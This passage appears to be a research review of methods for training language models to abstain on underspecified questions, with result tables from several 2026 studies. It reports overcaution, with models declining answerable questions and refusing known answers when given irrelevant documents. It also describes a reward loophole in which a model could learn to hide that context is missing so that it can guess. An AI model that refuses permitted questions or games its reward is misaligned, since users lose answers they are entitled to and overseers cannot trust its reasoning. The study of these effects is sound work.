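In May 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that the frontier models they tested did well on complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. Their sample included open-weight models, and the lowest rate matches that of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

To stop models from answering after they have identified missing information, they developed a training method called Judge-Then-Solve:

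1. The model learns a fixed format from 1,091 examples. It first lists the information it has, checks whether anything is missing, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE".
2. If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for following the format, for acting on its own verdict, and for giving the right kind of reply. Declining a complete question costs a point.
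4. A small adjustment favors shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an incomplete question, and longer reasoning when it fails on a complete one.

They compared this with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first, and with plain reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final reply:

| Model and method | Incomplete: gap identified | Incomplete: abstained | Complete: declined |
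|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, no change | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, no change | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
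| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

After Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they identified a gap. The format makes this likely because a model has to stop after writing "UNANSWERABLE".

The DeepSeek model also became much better at finding gaps, but Qwen3-30B improved little over the prompt alone. With Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B abstained on 6.6 percentage points more of the incomplete questions than with the prompt, but also on 4.1 points more of the complete ones. For that model, an instruction achieved most of what the training did. A system prompt similarly raised abstention in AbstentionBench.

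The drop in correctness on complete questions may be larger than the reported percentages. Gu and colleagues report that correctness fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3-30B. These percentages seem to exclude questions the model declined, because one variant in the study was correct on 89.0% while answering only 76.8%. If so, the share of all complete questions answered correctly fell to about 80% for the DeepSeek model and 88% for Qwen3-30B.

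The training problems were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine. The gains may extend to these other subjects, but the published averages combine them with mathematics. All of the tests remove something from the question, so they don't measure how the models handle a false premise or an ambiguous name. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once. Their grader treated a formula as a failure to abstain, so this training could discourage a reply such as "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs".

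### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually mentioned within the first quarter of their reasoning that information was missing, then kept reasoning. By contrast, the 83 participants in an experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

The researchers therefore designed a reward, published in September 2026, that takes away points for reasoning after the first mention of missing information:

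reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of sentences after that mention)

A reply counts as right if it correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. On an unanswerable question, a model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, reasons for another 30 sentences and then abstains scores 0.625. If it stops at sentence 10 and abstains, it scores 1.

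An unsupported answer earns 0.5 if the reasoning never mentions the missing context, but only 0.125 if the model mentions it in sentence 10 and continues reasoning to sentence 40. In principle, a model that is going to guess could therefore learn not to mention it. Tsvilodub and colleagues considered a related loophole, in which a model delays mentioning the missing context, but they found that training mostly shortened the reasoning instead.

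Training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) across four models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for right replies only, and with the same reward minus a penalty for length. The results for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench show what each reward contributed. Subjective questions and false premises appear separately from the other kinds, which include missing information:

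| Reward | Abstained: subjective or false premise | Abstained: other kinds | Correct on answerable: subjective or false-premise tests | Correct on answerable: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Early stopping | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Right replies only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Right replies, minus length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

The simple reward for correct replies raised abstention more than the early-stopping reward did. On mathematics problems with a missing quantity, it also matched or beat early stopping for three of the four models. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore seems to come from simply rewarding abstention. Early stopping's main advantages were shorter reasoning and fewer lost answers on AbstentionBench.

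Even so, the early-stopping version of Qwen3-4B declined 18.4% of answerable questions in a separate test. The method from Liu and colleagues, in which a probe interrupts the reasoning with a warning, declined 33.3% and caught slightly fewer unanswerable questions. The study does not report how many answerable questions the model declined before training, so the training's effect on that rate is unclear.

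The training set included AbstentionBench questions, so the improvement on subjective questions and false premises doesn't show that the skill carries over to new kinds of missing information. When people answered questions they shouldn't have, they sometimes supplied the missing information from their own situation, such as by naming their own country's leader when asked "Who is the prime minister?" The models were more likely to estimate a missing number.

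### Training the model or a separate selector

A developer can let a model answer every question and have a separate selector decide which answers to show, instead of teaching the model to abstain. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions that all have answers.

The first approach used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or reply "IDK", with confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompts. The second used 8,000 answers from the original model to train a copy of it, the selector, to predict which answers were correct. The selector's probabilities were adjusted on 500 further questions, and the system showed an answer only if its probability of being correct was above the threshold. A filter that needed less compute used the original model's own evaluation of its answers, adjusted in the same way.

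They tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. They also tested it on a second dataset, NQ-Open, without adjusting the probabilities again. These are the average results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates:

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined | NQ-Open: correct | NQ-Open: wrong | NQ-Open: declined |
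|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 45 | 34 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 43 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 22 | 6 | 72 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Original model's own judgement | 16 | 5 | 80 | 4 | 7 | 89 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 69 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

On TriviaQA, the selector was the best of the three methods that cut errors substantially. It gave more correct answers than the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. But it gave 19 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the model did with only a threshold in its prompt. Since every question has an answer, this difference roughly measures how many questions per 100 the system wrongly declined.

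The selector also adapted better to the new thresholds. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the selector answered fell from about 41% to 21%. The share for the best reinforcement-learning version fell by only 2 percentage points, so it had mostly learned to be cautious whatever the threshold. The selector has an easier task, because a program applies the threshold to its probability and the model doesn't have to interpret the instruction.

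Terven and colleagues tried three changes to the reinforcement learning, and none helped consistently. For example, matching the penalty to the threshold in the prompt improved the score in two training runs and worsened it in the third. Each run used only 504 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the worse approach in general.

The selector's reliability did not carry over to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 85%, no more than about 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Over both thresholds its net score was below zero, so always abstaining would have scored better. Strict grading explains part of this. A person reviewed 150 replies with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those the automatic grader had marked wrong were correct. Correcting these grades brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to zero and barely changed its advantage on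 TriviaQA.

Both datasets test recall, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a selector would reject "100 mg" when the owner hasn't given a weight. A selector trained only on complete questions might learn that a plausible dose is usually right.

### Refusal training with retrieved documents

Training a model to say "I don't know" can lead it to say so even when it knows the answer, if a search adds unhelpful documents to its context. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, give the example of a model that knows when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. If the search returns a passage about a new bobsled event instead of the closing ceremony, the model may reply "I don't know".

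Researchers first tested which questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory, then trained several versions of it. They trained one version, without documents, to say "I don't know" to questions the model had got wrong. They trained another on examples with irrelevant documents, to give the answer if the model already knew it and say "I don't know" if it didn't. They trained a third on only relevant documents, to always answer.

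The table shows how often each version wrongly refused. The first two columns of figures cover questions the model could answer from memory. The last covers all questions, since one of the ten documents always contained the answer:

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant document, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| "I don't know", without documents | 10.5% | 67.8% | 7.0% |
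| "I don't know", with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 23.0% |
| Answers only, with relevant documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even before refusal training, the model refused about a third of the questions it knew when given irrelevant documents, and refusal training without documents nearly doubled that share. Training with irrelevant documents raised the share of replies that were either correct answers or proper refusals from 29% to 62% when the documents were irrelevant. But the same version also carried refusal over to questions with a relevant document, where it should have answered. It refused 23% of them, and its overall score there fell from 86% to 79%.

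Joren and colleagues' fine-tuning had the opposite problem, making models abstain less than before. Both results suggest that training on "I don't know" replies doesn't simply teach a model to check whether its context is sufficient.

The version trained only to answer never refused in any of these settings, even when it couldn't answer correctly from its training and had no useful document. Whether the refusals in the middle column are mistakes also depends on the system's purpose. A shop's chatbot that must answer only from the shop's policies should decline when the search finds nothing relevant, even if the model could answer from its training.

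Zhou and colleagues propose that systems allowed to answer from memory first check the model's confidence without the documents. If it is high enough, the system gives the answer from memory. Otherwise, it compares the model's confidence with and without the documents, and abstains if the model still seems not to know. When the version of the model trained on irrelevant documents was given ten of them, this method reduced wrongful refusals to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a single confidence cutoff. They chose the cutoffs that worked best on separate questions, and the comparison covered only contexts with no relevant documents.
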